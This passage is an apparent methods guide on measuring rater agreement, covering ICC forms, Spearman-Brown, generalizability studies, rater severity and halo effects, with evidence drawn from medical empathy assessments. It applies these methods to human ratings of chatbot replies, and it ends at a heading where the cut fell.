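For more than two raters, or for totals such as CARE questionnaire scores, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated. This definition doesn't specify what counts as error. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, splits the variance of the scores into three parts when every rater scores every reply. S is the variance between replies. R is the variance between raters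 in how high they score overall, or their severity. E is the remaining variance, including random error and any tendency of one rater to favour a particular reply. The four most useful ICCs combine these parts differently.

| | Score from one rater | Average of k raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | S ÷ (S + E) | S ÷ (S + E/k) |
| Absolute agreement | S ÷ (S + R + E) | S ÷ (S + (R + E)/k) |

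The parts can be calculated by hand for Ana and Ben. Ana's scores differ from her average by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 points. The squares of these differences add up to 4, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of replies) gives a variance of 1. Ben's scores rise and fall exactly with hers, so all of this variance comes from real differences between replies. S is therefore 1 and E is 0. R is the variance of their two averages, 3 and 2, which is 0.5.

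The consistency ICC is then 1 ÷ 1, or a perfect 1, and the ordinary correlation coefficient is also 1. The absolute-agreement ICC is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. If the clinic averages the two raters' scores, the absolute-agreement ICC rises to 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.80. A researcher could report any of these three ICCs as "the ICC" for the same ten scores.

| Statistic | Ana and Ben | Ana and Chloe |
| --- | --- | --- |
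| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Percent agreement | 0 | 60 |
| Weighted kappa (squared differences) | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| ICC, consistency, one rater | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, one rater | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| ICC, absolute agreement, average of two | 0.80 | 0.86 |

(For Ana and Chloe, the standard estimate of R comes out slightly negative, and the table follows the usual practice of setting it to zero.)

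The right definition depends on how the scores will be used. If Ana and Ben both score every reply and the clinic only wants to know which replies are best, Ben's severity doesn't matter. If the clinic rejects any reply that scores below 3, three of the five pass with Ana and two with Ben. If Ana scores one chatbot while Ben scores its competitor, the competitor looks a full point worse just because Ben is more severe. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* draws the same distinction for ratings of attractiveness, and adds that Cronbach's alpha, a very common reliability statistic, reflects only consistency. Raters can therefore have a high alpha and still differ greatly in severity.

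Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating both consistency and absolute agreement. If consistency is clearly higher, the raters differ systematically, and the researcher should report both values.

Averaging raises reliability because errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when a single rating has reliability r:

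reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the ICC for a single rater is 0.5, the ICC for the average of three raters is 0.75, but a hospital that later has one nurse check each reply will get the single-rater reliability of 0.5. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, say that the form of ICC should match how people will use the scores in practice, and ask researchers to report which form they calculated, along with a confidence interval. Shrout and Fleiss described six forms in *Intraclass correlations* (1979), and a later scheme has ten. Having so many coefficients tempts researchers to search for the one that makes their data look best, according to ten Hove and colleagues.

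Koo and Li also suggest calling an ICC poor below 0.5, moderate up to 0.75, good up to 0.9 and excellent above that. They advise applying these labels to the whole confidence interval and using at least 30 varied subjects and three raters. Variety matters because greater differences between subjects raise the ICC even when rater error stays the same. Ana and Chloe's ICC of 0.75 comes from an S of 0.75 and an E of 0.25. If the five replies had been more alike, with an S of 0.1, the same rater error would have produced an ICC of 0.29. Raters who score only one capable chatbot's replies may therefore look unreliable, and adding some curt replies from busy doctors will make the same raters look much more reliable.

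### Training raters, and the agreement that follows

Medical schools train raters before the examination to reduce both severity differences and random error. The training usually includes written descriptions of what each score means, practice scoring a recorded encounter, and a discussion of why raters scored it differently.

*Examiner and simulated patient ratings of empathy* (Wright, McKendree and colleagues, 2014) describes a five-point empathy scale used in the final examination at Hull York Medical School in England. Two psychiatrists and two general practitioners wrote a description for each point. A student earns a 5 for picking up the patient's perspective and concerns throughout, a 3 for doing so only at some moments, and a 1 for delivering facts without sensitivity. Examiners and simulated patients (SPs) learned to use the scale before the examination, and the SPs were already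 very experienced. The scale is still an ad hoc rubric, but the doctors took more care over it than most such rubrics receive.

An examiner and an SP independently scored each of the 133 students at four stations. The ICC between their scores was 0.645 (confidence interval 0.59 to 0.69). Examiners averaged 3.69 and SPs 3.64, so neither group was noticeably more lenient. But in *Are evaluations in simulated medical encounters reliable among rater types?*, SPs and trained observers differed significantly on 21 of 30 communication items, and the SPs gave the higher score on 20 of those.

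Agreement at Hull York also varied by station:

| Station | ICC | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerns about a colleague's conduct | 0.754 | 0.67 to 0.82 |
| Planning a discharge from hospital | 0.658 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| Explaining a cancer diagnosis | 0.603 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Assessing suicide risk | 0.502 | 0.36 to 0.62 |

Wright and colleagues call the overall figure "substantial" and the highest "excellent". On Koo and Li's scale, the overall figure is moderate, the highest is moderate to good, and the lowest is poor to moderate. The ICC is for a single rating. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of the examiner's and the SP's scores would have a reliability of about 0.78, which is respectable for one question on a five-point scale. The raters agreed least about suicide risk, which is less reassuring because a clinic would most want a trustworthy score when the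 patient is in that much distress.

Wright and colleagues used a one-way ICC, the form used when different students are scored by different raters. It can't separate differences in severity between raters from other disagreement, so it counts both as error.

A German study by Simmenroth-Nayda, Heinemann and colleagues (2014), *Psychometric properties of the Calgary Cambridge guides to assess communication skills*, examined what happens to agreement after the training session. It tested a 28-item form based on the Calgary-Cambridge guide, a model of the medical interview. Thirty members of a general practice department attended a 90-minute session where they scored an eight-minute video of a student with an SP, compared their scores item by item and tried to reach a consensus. Each then rated five more videos at home, chosen to range from excellent to deficient, and rated them again three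 months later.

The raters were fairly consistent with themselves, as their overall scores in the two rounds correlated at 0.75. They were much less consistent with each other, with ICCs for individual items ranging from 0.05 to 0.57. The ICC for "empathises with and supports patient" was 0.41 in the first round and 0.37 in the second, and the ICC for responding to the patient's verbal and non-verbal clues was 0.26 and 0.25. This comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because an overall score based on 28 answers is more stable than any single answer. The confidence intervals are also very wide (0.19 to 0.86 for the empathy item in the first round) because there were only five videos, and having 30 raters does little to narrow them.

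Agreement was lower in the second round for 22 of the 28 items. The intervals are too wide to be sure of any single drop, but drops on so many items suggest that the effect of the training faded within three months, or that the raters took less care the second time. Either would be a reason to recalibrate raters during a long project as well as at the start. Simmenroth-Nayda and colleagues recommend the guide for assessing students but conclude that raters need thorough instruction first.

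Evidence on whether more rater training helps is mixed. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of examiner bias by Chong, Taylor and colleagues (2017), reports that untrained examiners give higher marks than trained ones, and that training examiners to grade communication stations reduced the variation between them. But *Examiner effect on the objective structured clinical exam*, a study at five medical schools, cites research in which additional rater training had no measurable effect on accuracy.

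### Hawks and doves

Examiners call a severe colleague a "hawk" and a lenient one a "dove". The 2017 review reports a study in which examiners' severity accounted for as much as 45 percent of the variance in scores. When the researchers removed the effect of severity from the communication scores of a six-station OSCE, the pass/fail result changed for 11 percent of candidates.

Other estimates of rater variance differ widely. In *Fairness and objectivity of a multiple scenario objective structured clinical examination*, the rater's identity accounted for 14 to 40 percent of the variance in grades at a station, or 21 to 50 percent after adjustment for students' performance elsewhere. The five-school study cites an analysis that attributed only 12 percent of the systematic variance to examiners and 87 percent to candidates. *Variance due to the examination conditions and factors associated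 with success* found that examiner variance at Paris-Saclay was well below the limit recommended by the Association for Medical Education in Europe.

Part of the spread probably arises because some researchers measured single stations and others measured whole examinations. A harsh examiner fully affects a student's grade at one station, but over a whole examination the student may also meet a lenient one. Defenders of the OSCE have long relied on such errors balancing out, though *Pass/fail decisions and standards* (2022) cites research that casts doubt on this.

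It is hard to predict which examiners will be strict. In *Examiner seniority and experience are associated with bias when scoring communication*, Chong, Taylor and colleagues (2018) analysed the scores that 237 examiners in Australia gave 517 students. The examiners gave 3, 5, 7 or 9 out of 10 on each criterion. Junior doctors gave 0.16 points more than senior doctors for general communication and 0.18 more for taking a history. Examiners who had examined more than five times before gave 0.14 points less for general communication than first-time examiners. Each of these differences is less than a tenth of the two-point gap between marks. The examiners' gender, speciality and type of job made no significant difference, and nor did seniority when they scored physical examination. The researchers suggest that this is because physical examination has a well-documented correct procedure, which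 leaves less to opinion. If so, clear descriptions of each level are especially important for scoring empathy.

These small gaps are averages over large groups, and two examiners of the same rank can still score very differently. The Paris-Saclay study attributes the variation more to individual behaviour than to status or speciality. Choosing only senior raters, or only clinicians, is therefore a poor substitute for measuring each rater's severity.

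Severity can also change during the day. The 2017 review describes examiners who gave borderline students lower marks after seeing several good ones, and a station where the first students of the day scored about 3 percent more than the last. Some examiners had extreme averages because they had read the scale upside down, with 1 as excellent and 5 as a fail.

Medical schools struggle to correct for hawks because examiners in parallel circuits see different students. If one examiner's students score low, she may be severe or they may be weak. People who evaluate chatbots have a large advantage here, because any number of raters can read the same transcript. They can have every rater score a shared set of replies, compare the averages, and show the rest in a different random order to each rater. A study with text replies that assigns each rater a separate batch gives up this advantage, and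 with it the chance to tell a severe rater from a batch of bad replies. (LLM judges have a severity of their own, which needs separate tests.)

### How good medicine's own evidence is

Cömert and colleagues found weaknesses in the evidence for eight OSCE communication scales, which makes medical education an imperfect benchmark for AI evaluation. Their 2016 review used a standard checklist to grade how well each of the twelve studies was done, and separately graded how good the scale turned out to be. The checklist is strict because the worst item in a category decides the grade for that category.

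Reliability was the best-studied property. Ten of the twelve studies examined it, six of them with excellent methods. But only three of the ten received a positive grade for the reliability they found, and six received a negative one. All seven studies that could be graded on content validity, meaning whether the items cover communication properly, received a negative grade.

None of the twelve studies reported measurement error, which is how far a score is likely to be from the true one, in points on the scale. An examiner who knows only that a scale's reliability is 0.7 can't say whether a student who scored 58 might really deserve 62, which matters when the pass mark is 60.

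The evidence has changed only somewhat since then. *Assessing communication skills during OSCE* (Piumatti, Cerutti and Junod Perron, 2021) tested one of the eight scales on 296 students in Geneva. The scale, which Switzerland uses in its national licensing examination, has four items, including one on responding to the patient's feelings and needs. It was chosen partly because examiners could use it without specific training. Its internal consistency was acceptable or better at nearly every station, but it did not pass the tests of measurement invariance needed to compare scores safely between stations. More than 80 percent of scores on every item were a 3 or a 4, out of a maximum of 4, so the scale was poor at telling weak students from better ones. Piumatti and colleagues recommend training examiners to make scores more coherent.

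*Professionalism and Empathy Assessment in Undergraduate Medical Students* (Rejjal, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published up to 2025. It describes observers' ratings as vulnerable to rater bias, halo effects and leniency, with standards that vary between settings. It appraised the studies' quality only descriptively, so it doesn't show whether their methods have improved since Cömert's review. *Assessment architecture, scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations*, a recent review of dental OSCEs, found alphas between about 0.61 and 0.86 in selected studies, again with large differences between examinations.

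Papers that cite weak results can also make them sound better than they are. *Do the teaching, practice and assessment of clinical communication skills align?* describes the Calgary-Cambridge guide as having "good validity and reliability", but gives item ICCs of 0.05 to 0.57 in the same sentence. A developer who chose an instrument because of that phrase would be badly misled.

Some AI evaluations already report agreement better than many of these studies did. In *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, three evaluators each scored 132 chatbot answers to dental patients. The paper specifies a two-way ICC for absolute agreement, reports it for both one evaluator and the average of three, and includes confidence intervals. It did not measure empathy, but empathy studies could report their ICCs the same way.

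### Agreement about one encounter, and telling people apart

All the ICCs so far measure whether raters agree about the same encounter or reply. A medical school deciding whether to pass a student, or a clinic choosing a chatbot, wants to know whether an average score distinguishes one student or chatbot from another. High agreement does not show this, because a student can be warm with one patient and clumsy with the next.

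Generalizability theory addresses both questions. A *generalizability study* splits the variance in scores among all the sources the design can separate, such as students, encounters and raters. A *decision study* then uses these variances to project how reliable an average would be with more encounters or raters.

Suppose a generalizability study of an OSCE finds a variance of 1 between students, 3 between encounters of the same student, and 1 for everything to do with raters. Two raters who watch the same encounter agree well, with an ICC of 0.8, because 4 of the 5 units of variance are real differences between encounters. But one rating of one encounter has a reliability of only 0.2 as a measure of the student, because differences between students account for only 1 of the 5 units.

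The school now has money for ten ratings per student. It could have ten raters watch one encounter:

1 ÷ (1 + 3 + 1/10) = 0.24

Or it could have a different rater watch each of ten encounters:

1 ÷ (1 + 3/10 + 1/10) = 0.71

Both plans use the same number of ratings, but the extra raters in the first plan only measure more precisely how the student did with one patient. In the second plan, having a different rater each time also keeps one harsh rater from affecting all ten scores.

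### How many patients it takes to score a doctor

Researchers have run decision studies on CARE in several countries. Matsuhisa, Takahashi and colleagues (2018), in *How many patients are required to provide a high level of reliability*, used the Japanese version, with 252 patients of nine doctors at a university hospital clinic in Nagoya. The variance between doctors was 6.94, and the variance between patients of the same doctor was 66.03. For an average over n patients:

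reliability = 6.94 ÷ (6.94 + 66.03/n)

This gives a reliability of 0.10 for one patient, 0.51 for ten and 0.80 for 38. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same numbers starting from the reliability of 0.80 with 38 patients. The reliability of a single rating is then 0.80 ÷ (38 − 37 × 0.80), or 0.095, and applying the formula to that value with ten patients gives 0.51.

The 0.10 from Nagoya isn't directly comparable with the 0.645 from Hull York. At Hull York, the examiner and the SP judged the same conversation. In Nagoya, each patient rated their own conversation with the doctor, about a different problem, and nobody else rated it. The 66.03 therefore combines differences in how strictly patients rate with real differences in how well the consultations went, and the design can't separate them. Two patients might have agreed closely if they had rated the same consultation, so the 0.10 doesn't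 show that patients are poor raters.

Even with a reliability of 0.80, a doctor's average is still uncertain. With 38 patients, its standard error is the square root of 66.03/38, or 1.3 points, which makes the 95 percent confidence interval about 2.6 points either way. Matsuhisa and colleagues set cut-offs at 36 and 42 for doctors who are clearly below or above average, and five of the nine doctors fell between them. Ranking the doctors by average would put the least certain result first, because the doctor with the highest average, 45.2, had ratings from only nine patients. By the formula, an average of nine ratings has a reliability of about 0.49.

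The figure of 38 is uncertain because it depends on how much nine doctors at one hospital happened to differ. Excluding the four doctors with fewer than 20 patients changes the variances to 6.37 and 71.30 and raises the requirement to about 45. The doctors also left out some patients, such as those with anxiety disorders, if they thought taking part might affect their condition. Those patients might well have rated empathy differently.

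In Hong Kong, far fewer patients were enough. Mercer, Fung and colleagues (2011), in *The Chinese-version of the CARE Measure reliably differentiates between doctors*, collected ratings from 984 patients of 20 doctors and concluded that 15 to 20 patients per doctor give a reliability above 0.8. Their published figures are not fully consistent. They report a reliability of 0.18 for one patient, from which the Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.69 for ten, but their table lists 0.77. Starting from 0.18, reaching 0.8 requires about 19 patients, so the conclusion holds at the upper end of their range.

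Hong Kong needed fewer ratings mainly because its doctors differed more. Some had no training in family medicine and others had passed the specialist college's examination, and their average scores ranged from 24.1 to 45.9, compared with 34.8 to 45.2 in Nagoya. When Mercer and colleagues looked only at the trained family doctors, who were more alike, the number needed rose to almost 30.

The original Scottish study's figure of 50 patients per doctor is higher than 38 because, according to Matsuhisa and colleagues, it is the number for the doctor who needed the most, whereas 38 gives an average reliability of 0.8. The Scottish method gives 53 for the Japanese data, so the two countries hardly differ. Bikker's figure for a practice nurse, about 60 patients, is somewhat higher than both.

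The number of ratings needed therefore depends on who is being rated, even when the questionnaire stays the same. For a reliability of 0.8, it is four times the ratio of the variance within doctors to the variance between them. For 0.9, it is nine times that ratio, which in Nagoya would mean 86 patients. If the variance between the Nagoya doctors had been half as large, a reliability of 0.8 would have required 76 patients instead of 38. Two versions of the same chatbot may well differ less than two doctors do, so an evaluator who uses the CARE figure of 38 could collect far too few ratings to tell them apart. Finding the right number requires a decision study with chatbots, different patient messages and several raters.

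## Checking human ratings for halo effects

Averaging enough ratings evens out careless scores and differences in raters' strictness. It helps much less if each rater forms one impression of a reply and uses it to answer every question. Suppose Ana gives the chatbot's reply about the breast lump a 4 for understanding, a 4 for concern and a 4 for clarity. The reply may be equally good in all three respects. Or Ana may have liked it, decided it was a 4, and written that number three times, in which case her three scores give the clinic only one piece of information.

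The second possibility is the halo effect. Chong and colleagues also use the term when one quality, such as good communication, influences the scores for other qualities.

### Where the idea comes from

In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, the psychologist Edward Lee Thorndike (1920) described the halo effect after studying how superiors rated their subordinates. He thought the scores for different qualities were too highly correlated to be separate judgements. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, repeats some of his figures. One judge rated 137 aviation cadets, and his scores for intelligence correlated 0.58 with leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. Intelligent cadets may well have made better leaders, but it is hard to see why intelligence should correlate so strongly with physique.

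Part of any such correlation can be real. William Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, therefore separated true halo, the correlation between the qualities themselves, from illusory halo, the correlation that rater error adds.

### Why correlations alone can't settle it

A correlation matrix lists the correlation between every pair of items on a form, but it can't show whether a correlation comes from the replies or from the rater. Suppose scores for understanding and concern share 1.5 units of variance, and each has 1 more unit of its own. Their correlation is then 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.6. The shared variance could come from the replies, because a chatbot that works out what frightens a patient is better placed to respond to the fear. It could also come from a halo effect, where a rater who likes a reply raises both scores.

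Correlations between ratings may not closely follow the true correlations between the qualities being rated. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlations between qualities differed widely. These differences had only a small effect on the correlations in the ratings, and only extreme differences affected them reliably. A later review, *Nature and consequences of halo error*, proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, partly because nobody had found a way to separate true halo from illusory halo.

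That review also disputes that halo is always harmful. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* explains that an overall impression can make specific ratings more valid if it is a good guide to the specific qualities, so removing halo sometimes makes scores worse. How much halo matters depends on what the scores are meant to show. It does little harm when a clinic wants a single empathy score and its raters' general impression is one of empathy, but a clinic that wants to know whether a chatbot is warm but unclear needs raters who can distinguish warmth from clarity.

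### How to check for halo

The easiest check is to count the forms on which every item has the same score, a pattern known as straight-line scoring. American residency programmes in emergency medicine rate each trainee doctor twice a year on 23 subcompetencies. *Straight Line Scoring by Clinical Competency Committees Using Emergency Medicine Milestones* (Beeson, Hamstra and colleagues, 2017) reports how often a trainee received the same score on all of them. *Program Effects as a Source of Construct-Irrelevant Variance in ACGME Milestone Ratings* warns that straight-line scoring in some programmes could hide real differences in competence. Few people are equally good at 23 things, so identical scores on a form that long are suspicious. They mean very little on a three-item form, especially if most of the replies deserve a 4.

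Many raters with a strong halo effect will still vary a few of their scores. To find such raters, Smith, McColgan-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond reliability*, used three scripted videos of a trainee pharmacist helping to treat a very sick patient. One performance was good overall, one mediocre and one poor, though the poor one included some acceptable behaviour. Twenty-two pharmacists scored 14 elements of each performance from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of each rater's scores within each video, then added that rater's three standard deviations to get a "spread score".

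Three raters had unusually low spread. The lowest was from an experienced teacher, the only rater to mark the poor performance "poor" on every element. The experienced raters as a group had an ICC of 0.60, which the researchers classed as good, so the agreement statistic did not reveal this pattern. The spread score flags raters who are far from the group's average, so it would miss a halo effect that the whole group shared equally.

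The next check is correlations between items, which are more informative when they come from two raters. If the shared variance comes from the replies, Ana's scores for understanding should predict Ben's scores for concern about as well as they predict her own, apart from ordinary disagreement between raters. If it comes from Ana's overall impression of each reply, they should predict Ben's much less well. MacDougall, Riley and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Halos and Horns in the Assessment of Undergraduate Medical Students*. Supervisors marked students' continuous performance and their reports, and a second marker marked the reports separately. The ICC was 0.72 between the supervisor's two marks, but 0.30 between the supervisor's mark for performance and the second marker's mark for the report.

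That is a large drop, but some of it may not be halo. Two people will disagree somewhat about any report, and the supervisor may have known things about the work that the second marker didn't. The comparison can also miss halo that both raters share. If Ana and Ben are both impressed by long replies, Ana's score for understanding will predict Ben's score for concern even when the replies show neither.

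Factor analysis identifies a small number of underlying dimensions that could account for the correlations between items on a form. Piumatti and colleagues applied it to the Swiss communication scale, whose four items cover responding to feelings, structuring the interview, verbal expression and non-verbal expression. Correlations between items ranged from 0.20 to 0.84. One factor was enough at each of the 24 stations, explaining 54 to 81 percent of the variance. Since a student can surely run a well-organised interview without making eye contact, a single factor is some reason to suspect halo. But factor analysis is based on the same correlations and can't show what causes them. The single factor that Sweeney and colleagues found in CARE is just as ambiguous.

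A *many-facet Rasch model* goes further by accounting for some of the ordinary reasons why scores rise and fall together. It predicts each score from the student's ability, the difficulty of the item and the severity of the rater:

ln(P<sub>k</sub> ÷ P<sub>k−1</sub>) = ability − difficulty − severity − step<sub>k</sub>

Here P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that the rater gives a score of k, and the step is how hard it is to get from k − 1 to k. For chatbot replies, the quality of the reply takes the place of ability. Suppose the model predicts that Ana will give a reply 3.2 for understanding, 3.8 for concern and 4.1 for clarity, and she gives it 4, 5 and 5. Her residuals, the actual scores minus the predicted ones, are 0.8, 1.2 and 0.9. If her residuals for the three qualities rise and fall together across replies, she probably has a general reaction to each reply that the model doesn't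 account for.

Iramaneerat and Yudkowsky (2007), in *Rater Errors in a Clinical Skills Assessment of Medical Students*, used such a model on an examination of 173 fourth-year students. Each student completed six tasks, each with a different simulated patient (SP) from a pool of 17. The SPs rated six skills, including history taking, counselling and interpersonal skills. Only one SP showed a halo effect. Four rated inconsistently, four kept their ratings near the top of the scale, and the SPs differed significantly in severity.

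On this evidence, halo was a smaller problem than severity. However, the model estimates ability from the same ratings, so a halo common to all the SPs would mostly have looked like real differences between students. Each student also saw each SP only once, which makes it hard to separate halo from a real change in performance. A student who did unusually well with one SP could have earned higher scores from that SP on everything. With chatbot transcripts, several people can rate the same reply. If only Ana's residuals are correlated, the cause is more likely to be how Ana rates than the reply itself.

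The strongest check is an experiment that changes one quality and holds the others fixed. The clinic could prepare two versions of the breast-lump reply that share the same sympathetic sentences, but explain the scan clearly in one and confusingly in the other. Each rater would see only one version, chosen at random. If the confusing version scores lower for warmth of tone, clarity has affected a score it shouldn't have. The clinic could then keep the explanation and remove the sympathy, to see whether the clarity score falls. Raters might reasonably feel that a confusing explanation shows a lack of care, so a narrow item such as "warmth of tone" is safer than "concern for the patient".

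In *The Power of One Word to Paint a Halo or a Horn* (2023), medical educators read one of two descriptions of a learner, which differed by a single word, and then rated the learner in a video. Those who read "above-average" gave an average of 15.1 out of 30, and those who read "below-average" gave 12.5. This shows that a reputation can change a total score, but not how far one quality affects the score for another. Measuring that takes an experiment like the one with two replies.

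### What an alpha of 0.985 means

Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the items on a questionnaire go together, and halo raises it. For k items that vary about equally and have an average correlation of r, it is:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula with items in place of raters. In *Teaching communication skills to OTL-HNS residents*, Beaudoin, Labbé and colleagues (2019) report an alpha of 0.88 for 10 items with an average correlation of 0.42 in one simulated scenario, and an alpha of 0.91 for 13 items with an average correlation of 0.45 in another. A long form can therefore have a high alpha even if its items are only moderately related.

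The CARE questionnaire had an alpha of 0.93 when its developers first reported on it. He, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Ethnicity and clinical empathy in primary care consultations*, found 0.985 in a web experiment. The two figures look similar, but rearranging the formula gives the average correlation behind each:

r = alpha ÷ (k − (k − 1) × alpha)

| | Alpha | Calculation for ten items | Average correlation between items |
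| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At development | 0.93 | 0.93 ÷ (10 − 8.37) | 0.57 |
| Web experiment | 0.985 | 0.985 ÷ (10 − 8.865) | 0.87 |

Two items correlated at 0.57 share about a third of their variance (0.57 squared). At 0.87 they share about three quarters, which is a lot for questions as different as whether the doctor listened and whether he made a plan with the patient. Three items with an average correlation of 0.87 would already have an alpha of 0.95, so the other seven add very little.

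One possible reason is redundancy, because several items are nearly the same question in different words. Other possible reasons are halo effects and inattention, if paid participants tick the same box for every item. The scoring may also have contributed slightly, because He and colleagues replaced each "does not apply" with the average of that person's other answers, which makes the answers more alike.

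The experiment's design is probably the main reason the items correlate so strongly. The 274 participants each watched one film of a GP seeing a patient with knee pain. Those who saw a consultation with a lot of empathy and optimism gave it an average of 45.2 out of 50, while those who saw one with little of either gave it 18.9. Nearly everyone who saw the better consultation scored it high on all ten items, so pooling the two groups raises the correlations between items.

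The published means and standard deviations allow a rough correction. Total scores had a variance of about 229 across all participants, but only about 56 among people who saw the same style of consultation. With an alpha of 0.985, error makes up 1.5 percent of 229, or about 3.4. If the better consultation raised all ten items about equally, the error among people who saw the same style is still 3.4, and their alpha is 1 − 3.4 ÷ 56, or 0.94. The average correlation between items falls to about 0.61, close to the 0.57 found when CARE was developed.

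So the figure of 0.985 is weak evidence of extra halo, although the remaining 0.61 could still include some. The experiment can't show how much, because the films changed empathy and optimism together. The same thing can happen when a study pools warm chatbot replies with curt ones from doctors, and it may partly explain why ratings of empathy, trust and quality for chatbot replies have moved together. Researchers should calculate alpha separately for each kind of reply before interpreting it.

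### What reduces halo

Using fewer items may reduce halo effects. *Asking for Less and Getting More* (2018) argues that raters observe less well when they have too much to attend to, and Smith and colleagues cite research in which longer checklists made raters more likely to rely on a global judgement. However, a shorter form covers less of empathy. If its items are only about warmth, for example, it doesn't measure understanding.

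The University of Illinois at Chicago shortened its communication scale from 18 items to 13 and added behavioural anchors, which describe what a doctor does to earn each score. According to *Evaluating the effectiveness of rating instruments for a communication skills assessment* (2009), simulated patients then spread their ratings more evenly across the scale, and the items fitted a Rasch model better. These results show an improvement, but they don't measure halo. The university also made both changes at once, so it is unclear which one helped.

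*Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes that used anchored scales. Independent raters agreed significantly, but their ratings still showed halo and leniency. Anchors are worth having for agreement, but an evaluator shouldn't assume they make raters judge each quality separately.

Giving different qualities to different raters has better support, because one rater's opinion of a reply's clarity can't affect its score for concern if someone else gives that score. The gap between 0.72 and 0.30 in MacDougall and colleagues' data suggests how much can change when a second person does the marking. *Two models of raters in a structured oral examination* compared examiners who stayed at one station with examiners who followed a candidate through all of them. The examiners who followed candidates produced more reliable scores,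 but the pattern of correlations suggested that halo was part of the reason, so choosing a design by reliability alone could mean choosing the one with more halo.

However, splitting the work makes the scores depend on each rater's severity again. If Ben is strict and he alone scores concern, every chatbot will look cold. The clinic can avoid this by rotating the qualities among raters, so that each person scores concern for some replies and clarity for others.

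A clinic with only a few raters can have each of them score one quality for every reply before moving on to the next quality. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, which concerns written applications to a degree course, calls this horizontal scoring and cites research in which it reduced halo. The method suits chatbot replies because raters can reread them as often as they like, though they may remember their earlier judgments. The nursing review cites a Rasch analysis in which the order of the criteria influenced halo, so it makes sense to vary the order between raters.

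Little evidence supports rater training. In *How well do internal medicine faculty members evaluate*, a structured form made doctors' observations of trainees more accurate, but an instructional videotape did not. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research on two other assessments in which training failed to improve raters' competence. These results concern accuracy and competence in general, so training aimed specifically at halo could still work. Anyone who tries it should test it with pairs of altered replies, because lower correlations after training could mean only that raters have learned to make their scores differ.

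## Deciding whose rating counts: patient, simulated patient, observer or clinician

Raters unaffected by the halo effect can still disagree about a reply because they know different things. A woman who has found a lump knows what she was afraid of when she read the chatbot's answer. A nurse who reads the exchange the next morning doesn't, but she has seen hundreds of such messages and can recognise an evasive answer. If the woman gives the reply a 5 and the nurse a 3, the average of 4 describes neither reaction, so the clinic has to decide whose rating to use for the question it is asking.

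### Clinicians who rate themselves

Much of the research on doctors' empathy relies on self-ratings, which are easy to collect. *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments* (Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) compared the Jefferson self-report scores of 51 experienced physicians in Brazil with ratings from 945 of their patients. For each doctor, 18 to 25 patients filled in both the CARE questionnaire and the JSPPPE, the five-item Jefferson scale for patients. The doctors' scores correlated 0.01 with their average CARE rating and 0.23 with their average JSPPPE rating, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

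With 51 doctors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.28 for CARE and from −0.05 to 0.48 for the JSPPPE. The study therefore rules out a strong link with CARE but not a moderate one with the JSPPPE. Some link with the JSPPPE would not be surprising, because the same team wrote both Jefferson scales and worded many of the questions similarly.

The Brazilian team repeated the comparison with 86 senior students and residents at three teaching hospitals in *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients' assessments of physicians-in-training empathy* (Bernardo, Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, 2019). The trainees' scores correlated 0.20 with CARE and 0.15 with the JSPPPE, again not significantly. One subscale correlated significantly with the JSPPPE in each study, but it was "perspective taking" in the first (0.30, compared with 0.01 in the second) and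 "compassionate care" in the second (0.24, compared with 0.07 in the first). The second study reports 18 correlations, so chance alone would make about one of them significant.

Some of these trainees were rated by only three patients, and such noisy averages pull correlations towards zero, so the true link may be a little stronger than measured. Hojat and colleagues cite two other small studies, with correlations of 0.24 among 27 residents and 0.48 among 36. In their own survey, patients gave an average of 30.1 out of 35 to doctors in the top third for self-rated empathy and 28.8 to those in the bottom third, but the difference was not significant.

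Self-ratings agree poorly with other people's ratings even when they cover a single conversation. The Geneva students rated the empathy they had just expressed, and their ratings barely correlated with anyone else's. A doctor may sincerely try to think like her patients and fail to show it when she is busy, so the Jefferson scale may agree poorly with other ratings partly because its questions are about general attitudes, but that is probably not the whole explanation.

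Hoffstädt, Stouthard and colleagues (2020), in *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, found the same with experienced doctors. After 41 consultations about incurable breast cancer, patients and oncologists each rated the oncologist's empathy from 0 to 100. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.12, and patients gave an average of 85 while oncologists gave themselves 62. Clinicians were more favorable than patients in a large hospital survey that Hoffstädt and colleagues cite, where 78 percent of clinicians but only 54 percent of patients believed that encounters contained enough empathy. Researchers can't correct self-ratings by subtracting a fixed amount if the direction of the error changes.

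### Raters and instruments in Geneva

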